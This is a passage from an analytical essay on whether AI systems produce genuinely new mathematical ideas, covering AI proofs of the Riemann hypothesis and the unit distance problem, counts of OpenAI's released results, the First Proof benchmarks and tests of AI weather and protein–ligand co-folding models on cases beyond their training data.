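| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17.4 million lines of Lean | nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau's rewrite, 25 November | about 76,000 lines of Lean, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | nothing |
| Liu's written proof, late November | more than 550 pages | nothing |
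| Holtz's derivation, 2 December | short | the main arithmetic bound |

Luke Sernau of Anthropic produced the rewrite with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a study guide that includes a census of the published results the Lean code uses. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, shortens the analytic part but does not derive the estimate that accounts for most of the difficulty.

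*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) is the most useful version for tracing the ideas. It follows Sernau's arrangement and relies only on results from the existing literature, without referring to the Lean code. This does not establish Yau's view, because proofs that introduce new concepts also start from known results. Any new concepts would be among the constructions that fill Liu's 550 pages, and specialists will need some time to decide which of those have precedents.

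Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would not call the Lean version a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. This seems too strict, because the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands why. They do have a point about originality, because the Lean check doesn't establish whether the chain of theta lifts is a routine extension of earlier work or the start of a new theory.

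Claude's share is also hard to separate from Alpöge's. Torres cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the analogy with Stepanov's method and steered the work towards it, and Claude contributed the length of the chain and much of the technical argument. If specialists find a new concept in the proof, they will still have to work out where it came from.

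### How a step looks before and after

The steps of a proof tend to look more obvious in hindsight, as Jacob Tsimerman points out in the companion paper. He writes that nothing in the finished proof is all that surprising. Yet when he briefly looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture himself, he considered number systems of increasing size and found them "very scary", because the construction can be set up in so many ways and most attempts of this kind fail.

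Sawin explains more exactly why people would have given up on this approach. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system, keep it fixed and let the number of points grow. Sawin calculated that this only gives Erdős's original bound again, whichever system one chooses. If larger systems had given slightly better results, people would have had a reason to try a whole sequence of them, but this result makes the choice of system seem not to matter. The final proof goes from the grid to the towers without this discouraging intermediate step, so someone who reads only the proof won't see it.

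Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof was to find, which he developed with colleagues at Cambridge. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits mean about 1,000 possibilities, and 30 bits mean more than a billion.

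For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof would ordinarily count as one bit, but he says a surprising hint should count for more. An expert who gave the conjecture a 1% chance of being false would learn log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from being told to try to disprove it. The next hints lead from the grid to other number systems and then to a sequence of systems of increasing size. Gowers thinks the whole series of hints is fairly short because many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related conjecture of Erdős would need a much longer series, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

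He admits that he is "speculating wildly". One weakness of the measure is that people write the hints after seeing the proof, so they know which ones to include. Hindsight can make the series of hints too short, just as it can make a single step look too easy.

Wood's thought experiment has the same weakness. She believes the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they spent reading the model's proof. This may well be true, but nobody can test it now. She also says nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group without the model's proof. According to Bloom, a human discovery would have required several unlikely events to coincide. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something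 Erdős believed, persist with other number systems and know enough class field theory to finish.

How obvious a step looks also depends on the reader's background. Shankar notes that fixing the primes and varying the number system is a familiar change of perspective in parts of number theory. Shankar, Litt and Wood had little or no experience with the unit distance problem before they saw the solution, so they came to it as experts on the tools it uses. Most people who had spent years on the problem knew the geometry better than those tools, and for them the step came from a distant field.

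Readers of the unit distance proof could also examine the model's written reasoning. Shankar reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. That looks more like search than recall. However, Gowers cautions that a good deal of additional thinking may lie behind each written step, and experiments on small models have shown that a model's answer does not always follow from its written steps.

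An opinion recorded beforehand is the best protection against hindsight. Most specialists believed the unit distance conjecture, those who tried problem 1196 started with probability, and number theorists expected a quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. By that standard, all three proofs were surprising, even though readers later recognised most of the parts in two of them. Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a model finding one by luck, without deep insight. But in May he predicted that models would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed. The Riemann hypothesis is an obvious candidate, and specialists can still write down which steps they expect to be new before they read Liu's proof.

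## Whether recombination can be told apart from new ideas

Specialists recognised most of the parts of the AI proofs they analysed. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026), the mathematician Kasra Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier likewise argue that AI's advances in mathematics are generally either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, or new uses of known techniques that experts had missed. They had not yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but they expected this to change, probably soon.

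Counting AI results can show whether most are counterexamples, but not whether the rest contain new theory. A counterexample can also be a result that uses a known technique in a new place. Rafi and Schneier's example of such a use is the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is a counterexample.

### Counting counterexamples

The part about counterexamples looked plausible when the essay appeared. Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all of the most famous problems language models had solved by then were solved with counterexamples. Two later counts give a different result.

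On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Quanta Magazine put the number of results at 377). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. OpenAI presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42%, and the rest depend on human checking. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research at this level.

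OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced a result for about 9% of them and a full solution for about 6%. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), objects that OpenAI has not shared how it selected the problems or how often attempts failed. The approximate total gives an overall rate, but a list of the failures would test the thesis better. If the model had failed mainly on problems that need new theory, that would support Rafi and Schneier, but if it had failed just as often on problems close to known methods, we would learn little about new ideas from the failures.

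The second count starts from a list of open problems rather than one company's results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

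The difference between a fifth and a quarter is too small to show that AI finds relatively fewer counterexamples than people do. Even with 100 AI results in the sample, chance could easily move a share of 20% by eight points in either direction. But the count contradicts the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. The count's weakness is that papers mention a problem often when it has a name and a precise statement, so a mathematician who invents a new subject may not solve anything on such a list.

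Both counts also depend on what people call a counterexample, which Gowers shows is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number *N* such that every odd number above *N* is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the statement that no such *N* exists, but nobody would call it a counterexample, because all the difficulty is in proving the claim about sums and none is in choosing *N*. Gowers adds that we tend to speak of a counterexample only when we had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. Few experts firmly believed that every group is sofic, so he would call OpenAI's non-sofic group an example. The same proofs can therefore give a different share of counterexamples depending on what people believed beforehand.

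A counterexample can contain a new idea. In 1981 Gluskin studied how different two symmetric convex shapes in *n* dimensions can remain when they are stretched and tilted to match as closely as possible. He took the convex hulls of randomly chosen points and their mirror images, and showed that two such shapes are usually about as different as any two symmetric convex shapes can be. Gowers calls this idea "beautiful and highly influential". Treating counterexamples as less impressive than proofs would underrate Gluskin's result.

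### A stricter meaning for the word

The other part of the thesis is harder to test, because every formal proof is a combination of axioms and earlier results. This is true even when a proof introduces new definitions, since anyone can replace a defined term with its definition. So no theorem strictly needs a new concept. If "recombination" only means that each step follows from something known, it applies to all of mathematics and the thesis can't be false.

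What new concepts do is make proofs manageable. Suppose a notion *D*₀ is already known, and each of 30 new definitions, *D*₁ to *D*₃₀, mentions the one before it twice. Writing *D*₃₀ out in full then takes

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

copies of *D*₀. With the definitions, it takes 30 lines. One could therefore call a proof recombination if it stays about as short when its author may only use terms from the earlier literature. Such a test would be possible in Lean, at least in principle, but it would also reward handy abbreviations that nobody else ever needs. It needs a further condition, which is that other people use the concept on other problems.

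The quasi-Riemann proof shows why both conditions matter. Leech and colleagues suggest that its originality may be "nothing much", even though it proves a new sieve, a tool for sifting primes out of other numbers. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other papers in the release and at least one later paper already cite it. But a paper can use the theorem without using the sieve, and a citation can count as evidence of a new concept only if it concerns the method.

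Some people use a much lower standard. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats discoveries as absent from the training data by definition. On that definition, AI has made hundreds of discoveries, and the thesis isn't about discovery. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". This need not contradict Rafi and Schneier, who accept that finding an unexpected connection is a form of creativity, because a clever new idea can be much smaller than a new theory.

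In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an established way of thinking, as when a chess player discovers a strong new opening without changing the rules. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her examples include non-Euclidean geometry, which gives up one of Euclid's axioms. In these terms, Rafi and Schneier accept that AI can do the first but deny that it can do the third. Many AI results, such as the step in the unit distance proof that lets the number system grow without limit, are better described as exploratory than as recombination.

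Boden's distinction helps to state the thesis, but to apply it to a case, someone has to judge where the established way of thinking ends. That step was exploration to number theorists, but a geometer who had only worked with grids might see it as closer to transformation.

### How much human mathematics would pass

A test that most human mathematicians fail can't show that AI lacks something they have. Nobody seems to have counted how many human papers introduce a concept that others go on to use, but mathematicians' accounts suggest that the share is small. Roman Sauer, writing in the same collection as Wilton, repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. One of Sauer's tricks is to replace a smooth shape with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says "could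 not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". Both solutions would fail by the strictest standard, and so would the papers in which Sauer reused the trick.

The mathematician David Bessis gives an example of what passing might look like. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes the second-best theorem of his career as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. He says the innovation was in the definitions. Someone who judged the work by the difficulty of the proof, or by counting solved problems, would miss it.

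Gowers would be convinced that language models had cleared an important hurdle if one found a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with *n* dimensions and three positions in each dimension without having three in a line. (In the card game Set, which corresponds to *n* = 4, the answer is 20 cards.) For large *n*, the solution lowered the best upper limit from 3^*n* divided by slightly more than *n* to about 2.756^*n*. The method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and a flurry of other results followed. The proof was only a few pages long and built no extensive theory, so although it would meet Gowers's standard, it might not meet Rafi and Schneier's.

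Gowers guesses that the models do best on problems that can be solved by trying many fairly ordinary ideas, because they have broad mathematical knowledge and can keep trying after many failures. People may keep an advantage where a search has so many branches that it is feasible only with good judgement about which ones to drop, though Gowers thinks such judgement may emerge in the models within a year or two. His explanation is easier to test than the original thesis because it predicts which problems the models will fail on.

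### Problems with unpublished answers

To find out whether models can do more than recall, researchers need problems whose solutions the models cannot have read. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects problems that its contributors have solved in the course of their own work but have not published. It has held three rounds, each with ten problems:

| Round (2026) | Longest human proof | Best score | Solved by at least one system |
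|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | 2, in the organisers' own tests | unclear |
| June | 8 pages | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| October | 12 pages | 9 | 10 |

In February anyone could take part in the test. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organisers got confident proofs of all ten statements from the models they tried, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. An archived web page contained a sketch of the proof for another problem, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. OpenAI believed six of its own ten answers were probably right, though human experts had given its models feedback.

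For the stricter June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for problems that require a nonstandard insight. They tried the candidates on public models and dropped two that followed quickly from published results. Contributors had to record in advance how novel their arguments were, to guard against hindsight. The organisers then ran four systems without human help, and 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system produced each one. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the best score as six, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives it as "six or seven".

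The results partly support Rafi and Schneier. Systems tended to do best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three solved problem 2 by translating a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Some copied phrases and labels from the published paper without citing it. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems may not have been harder but tended to be further from the literature in subject or in the ideas they needed. Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the best system, said that in some cases the systems lacked one more "critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used.

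On three other problems, however, systems found arguments that differed from the human ones. One solution to problem 5, about equations with random influences, impressed the referees with its novel approach. An argument can be novel in this sense without introducing a new concept, but these arguments do show that the systems were not limited to the specialists' approaches, which they had no way of looking up.

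First Proof (2026) announced the October results. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems in a single attempt at each, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness from Schmitt's team that calls Astra and other models many times and checks their work, solved nine for $1,888. This fits Gowers's guess that repeated attempts matter a great deal. The three other systems solved four, three and none. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system that solved three declined to answer five of the problems, and that three of the five systems could search the web. The solutions were unpublished, but those systems could still find methods online.

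*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the last two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed, so the table may not show a real upward trend. If Williams was right in June that the failures were further from the literature, the October systems may reach further than the earlier ones. But the new problems may have been closer to published work.

None of this tests the strongest part of the thesis. *First Proof* (2026), the project's founding paper, limits the experiment to the last stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks. A human proof of at most 12 pages also leaves little room for a new theory, so even solving all ten problems would be compatible with what Rafi and Schneier say.

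Harder problems can come closer to distinguishing recombination from new ideas. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures, still open in August 2026, that Thomas Bloom chose because he thought a solution would very probably contain important new ideas. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. One would expect this if the thesis were true, but the problems are also hard in other ways, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean, sometimes without the standard results they needed. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famously difficult problem may fall to a small change in existing methods. Using the two solutions as evidence against the thesis would still require showing that they contain the new ideas Bloom expected.

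### Models that stop at a date

Another way to rule out recall is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date and ask it for something that people discovered later. Historians have already judged which of those discoveries introduced new concepts, so researchers don't have to wait for that judgment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on texts from no later than 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

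Researchers must first check that no text from after the cutoff has leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests this with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It measures how surprising each event's description is to a model and whether the model can recall the event when asked. In the historical models tested, surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates, as expected. A correct answer about a later event would suggest a leak. But a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the data are clean, since the model might have learned it from a modern account. One modern preface in an old physics book could be enough to spoil a test involving general relativity.

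The opposite problem is that a model may have learned too little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, found that the model's predictions of historical records worsen gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that supply most of its later material end in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's until 1856. A physics model with a cutoff in 1911 would probably have the same weakness. Its training data would include dozens of textbooks covering the mechanics of the 1880s, but perhaps only a few papers on Einstein's first ideas about gravity, from 1907.

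General relativity also shows how hard it is to judge a theory by its parts. Its central equation is

*R*_μν − ½*Rg*_μν = (8π*G*/*c*⁴) *T*_μν.

The left side describes how spacetime curves, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Geometers had worked out the mathematics of curvature before 1911, and *T* came from special relativity. Einstein added the idea that *g*, which fixes distances and times, is also the gravitational field. This is a standard example of a new concept because it let physicists ask questions, for instance about black holes, that made little sense in the old terms. It could still be called a recombination of geometry and physics, and a test of novelty based only on whether the ingredients already existed would not count it as new.

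The experimenters would also have to avoid giving the answer away. Asking a model trained only on text from before 1911 whether gravity might be a form of curvature would give it the hardest step. They could start with no hints and add them one at a time until the model succeeds, much as Gowers measures how difficult a proof was to find. If the model failed, it might simply be weak, since there is far less text from before 1911 than on today's web.

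A comparison would deal with that last problem better than a single famous case. Researchers could test the same model on two groups of results from the decades after its cutoff, some that historians regard as new combinations and some that needed a new concept, matched as closely as possible for difficulty. Gowers suggests a similar test, with a carefully designed set of problems for weaker models partly shielded from the literature. If a model found many of the combinations but none of the results that needed a new concept, that would support the thesis. Equal success on both groups would count heavily against it.

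### What would settle the matter

A single case would refute the claim that AI cannot produce new theory if a model introduced a definition or method that earlier work does not contain, and other people used it to solve problems it was not made for. The idea would also have to come from the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, which leaves little room for human steering. In other cases, it is less clear whose idea it was. For its *open problems* benchmark, Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas are unambiguously the AI's. It rejected one solution after an author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning.

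It is harder to confirm the thesis, because a new concept might always appear in the next result. The absence of new concepts so far only means something in comparison with how often people produce them. Suppose one human solution in 1,000 contains such a concept, and that an AI is exactly as good as people in this respect. The chance that 372 AI results contain none is then

0.999³⁷² ≈ 69%,

so finding none would be unremarkable. If the human rate were one in 100, the chance would be only about 2%, and finding none would be strong evidence that AI lags behind. Somebody could estimate the human rate by taking a random sample of solved problems from, say, 1990 and asking specialists which of the solutions introduced something that later papers used.

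The same specialists could not yet judge the October results in this way. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on groups did not appear in print until 1846. Mathematicians now read and reuse new work much faster, but they still need time to find out whether an idea is useful beyond the problem it solved.

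## Predictions about weather, molecules and materials tested against measurement

Predictions in the natural sciences are often quicker to judge than new mathematical ideas. Anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather a few days later, and chemists can compare a predicted molecular structure with a measured one. Researchers in these fields can also often measure how closely a test case resembles the training data, which is much harder for a proof.

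Physics-based weather models use the equations for moving air to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn this from past weather, usually from the years since 1979 in ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, one such AI model, takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe, predicts their values six hours later and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

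### Hurricanes missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They measured a storm's strength by sea-level air pressure, which falls as a tropical cyclone intensifies. They removed every global weather map with pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics from the data for 1979 to 2015. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale.

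For comparison, the researchers made a training set of the same size by removing other maps at random. They made two more sets, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and the other without strong storms in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the four reduced sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

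In a typical case, Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers made 255 forecasts with each group of five networks, using slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full data, or on data with random gaps, reached pressures below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

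The random gaps in the training data did no harm, so the missing storms caused the problem, not the smaller amount of data. Ordinary test scores did not reveal it, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

The training data for these networks still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm, and the networks did not transfer what they had learned from one to the other.

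The networks transferred some of what they learned about strong storms between oceans. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, which could have limited what the networks learned to one ocean. The researchers call this transfer translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms to stronger ones.

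The successful forecasts did not follow the physics closely either. In a real cyclone, the wind speed *V* at a distance *r* from the centre approximately satisfies

*g* × slope = *V*²/*r* + *fV*,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *f* depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude, and the slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees from the equator, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a rise of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this rule, whether or not the training data included strong storms. As with Vafa's simulated planets, good predictions did not require the correct law.

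### Rain in Dubai

Forecasts of a storm in April 2024 may be an example of translocation. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. The AI model GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead.

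The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers found that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depends partly on conditions as far away as the Atlantic and the Pacific, so the network could have learned from those storms. They did not retrain GraphCast without them, which would have been very expensive, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Similar examples are not always enough, since another model, FuXi, learned from the same historical data and predicted less than 33 millimetres. GraphCast also did poorly on the heaviest storms of this type anywhere, those with more than 90 millimetres of rain.

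A model that generates storms may be able to extrapolate further than one that forecasts them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a generator that was trained without the most severe storms but still produced storms beyond the range of its training data, extending towards the longest and most intense of those left out. This task is easier than Sun's, because a generator only has to produce a believable severe storm, not predict which storm will become severe.

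### Records for heat, cold and wind

Retraining a model is expensive, so other researchers have tested existing models on weather that broke records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first version August 2025) defined records as the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month at 244,450 places on land. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The heat records make up only about one in 1,100 of that year's cases, so errors on them hardly affect an average score.

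One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all cases, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every interval between forecast and event. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions could not go far beyond the old record.

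Zhang and colleagues chose records because a value beyond the range of the training data also lies outside the convex hull. Exceeding the range is a stricter condition than lying outside the hull, which Balestriero and colleagues had found to be true of almost every image. But the range is local. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Baghdad, and a global model learns from both places, so a local record may not be new to the model, as in Dubai.

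Two studies from October 2026 object instead that the comparison was unfair to the AI models. Those models issue a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 39 °C. On days that turn out hotter than 39 °C, it is too low by 2 degrees on average, and on days hotter than 41 °C, by 3. The shortfall grows with the threshold even though the forecaster knows the exact probabilities. HRES calculates one possible future rather than an average, so it predicts extreme values more often.

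Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also looked only at cases in which both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But a fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. If a model gives a record a probability *p*, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A model that gives 10% to a record that then falls scores 0.81, and one that gives it 40% scores 0.36. False alarms count too.

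Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, applied this to two AI ensembles and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022:

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
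| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges cover forecasts made between 12 hours and five days ahead. The statistical correction removed most of the difference in missed records, so the physics-based ensemble's misses came largely from forecasts that were too cool or too close together. But the corrected ensemble predicted more records than occurred, and its Brier scores remained worse than the AI models'.

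The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the HRES forecasts, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases were in both. When the researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead and sometimes fell behind. At 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, the AI models' Brier scores for records were again better than those of the physics-based ensemble, by 7% to 19%.

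In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based one at forecasting record-breaking heat two days ahead. The AI ensembles were 18% to 34% better on a score that covers both the probability and the size of the event. They were 55% to 62% better for heat that exceeded the record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum.

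This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 cases in 2022 were so extreme, and some of them were probably from the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from cases in which the extreme heat did not occur, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Part of that excess may be an artefact of defining the records with ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from the physics-based model's. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18% less accurate than the physics-based ensemble. This figure is also hard to interpret, because the cases were selected by their outcome, as in Zhang's main comparison.

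The results for wind are less favourable to AI. Some of the AI ensembles lost their advantage as the thresholds rose, and one performed worse at every threshold. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, the ranking for heat and cold depended on the dataset, but HRES had smaller errors on wind records with both datasets.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did. However, it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Its training data included strong cyclones, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain this. ERA5, which supplied much of those data, also underestimates cyclone winds.

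Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models generally remain better at forecasting record-breaking events. But only a handful of the studies covered records, and nearly all of those tested single forecasts. The review leaves out preprints, including the two ensemble studies from October. For heat, those two studies are a good reason to reject the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, although Wessel and colleagues add that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

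The objection about averages does not explain the results of Sun's cyclone experiment. All of Sun's networks produced single forecasts and learned in the same way, so averaging should have weakened the storms in all their forecasts, but only the networks trained without strong storms failed so badly. A similar experiment with one of the new ensembles would be needed to show whether they have the same weakness.

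### Drugs and their binding pockets

Many drugs work by attaching themselves to a protein. The small molecule that attaches is a ligand, the hollow it fits into is a binding pocket, and its position and shape in the pocket are its pose. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the structure of the protein and the ligand together. They learn from structures that laboratories have measured and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if

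√((*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *n*) < 2 Å,

where each *d* is the distance between an atom's predicted and measured positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

These models have improved quickly. In *PoseBusters* (2023), the best neural network succeeded on 12% of complexes that were not in its training data, far fewer than conventional programs did. The neural networks did worse on proteins unlike those in their training data. On a later version of this test, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 80.5% of cases, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

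A benchmark called Runs N' Poses shows how much of this success depends on familiar cases. As *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes it, the benchmark contains 2,600 measured structures, each with a score for its similarity to the training data. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands from the least familiar group, with similarity scores below 20 out of 100. Each model produced 25 poses per ligand. These are the success rates, with and without the paper's own addition to three of the models, SoupFold:

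| Model | Most confident pose | Average of all 25 poses | Most confident pose, with SoupFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% | 25.6% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% | 24.4% |

*Pearl* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 74.4% of cases on the whole benchmark. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the larger one counts a case as solved if any of five poses is correct, but the drop is far too large for this difference in scoring to explain most of it.

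None of the newer models in the table, even with SoupFold, scores higher than AlphaFold 3, from 2024. With only 90 ligands, each success rate could be off by about nine points, so small differences between models mean little. Pearl reached 85.9% on the whole benchmark, but this does not show that it handles unfamiliar cases better, because the 90 ligands come from 83 structures, about 3% of the benchmark. A model could fail on all of them and still score 97%.

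It can also be hard to establish that a test structure is new. *BioEmu2* (2026) left out 584 of the benchmark's structures because researchers had deposited them in the archive before the training data cutoff, even though the archive released them after it.

Unfamiliar cases may be harder for reasons unrelated to training, such as having larger or more flexible ligands. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* avoids this problem by starting from known complexes and changing the binding pocket or the ligand so that the two should no longer fit. Changing a few of the protein's amino acids, for example, can fill the space the ligand needs or put repelling charges next to each other. The models often kept the ligand in its original pose anyway. They sometimes moved it partly out of the pocket, so they responded to the chemistry to some degree.

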